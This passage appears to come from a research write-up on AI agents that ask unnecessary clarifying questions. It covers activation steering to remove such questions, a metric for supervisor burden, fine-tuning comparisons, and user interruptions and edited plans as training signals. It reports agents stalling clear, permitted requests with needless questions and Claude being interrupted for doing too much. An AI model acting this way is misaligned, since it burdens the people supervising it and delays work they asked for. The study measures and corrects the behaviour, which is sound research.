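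The researchers used these labels to find a pattern of activity in each model that indicated whether it was about to ask a question. Changing this pattern at the moment of decision turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, depending on the model. Changing random patterns in the same way had almost no effect. In four of the five models, another pattern correctly indicated that the request was clear even when the model went on to ask, so there was no need to train those models to recognise ambiguity.

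They measured success by the burden on a supervisor with limited attention:

B = (W + 2I) / N

where N is the number of tasks, W the number that the supervisor watches and I the number of interventions. If the supervisor watches 40 tasks out of 100 and intervenes in 30, the burden is 1.0. If they still watch 40 but intervene in only five, it is 0.5. Adjusting the model's activity only when the request seemed clear and a question was coming removed most of the burden, and the model still asked questions when it needed to. Simply instructing the model not to ask made the burden worse.

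Those adjustments take place while the model runs, and making them permanent was less reliable. The researchers compared behaviour cloning on the corrected answers with training that altered only the layers involved in the decision. The narrower training worked better on one model, where cloning damaged behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve. Cloning worked better on three others, and results on the fifth varied between repetitions. The researchers had written down two rules to predict which method would suit a model, and both failed. Cloning looks like the sensible default, but it needs checking on each model.

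These are small models choosing between three items, and only five of the 13 model families considered were suitable for the study. Labels from real users would also be much messier. In Anthropic's data, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions. They also interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), because they had already received enough help (7%) or because they had changed the requirements (5%). A training method that treated every interruption as a sign of a bad action would often penalize the agent when it had done nothing wrong.

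The simulated supervisor in this study also reacted to questions the agent had already asked, so the study doesn't test training on proactive feedback. Edited plans could provide such feedback for training. When a user replaces a step, the original and the replacement form a preference pair for the same situation, much like the rejected and corrected movements in PHIL. The pair would be easy to collect, and the user would have read the step they rejected. But unlike PHIL's corrections, an edited plan may not have been carried out when the user approves it, and the plan-then-execute experiment found that people sometimes replace a good step with a worse one. A training method would therefore need to check the edited plan's outcome before using the pair.
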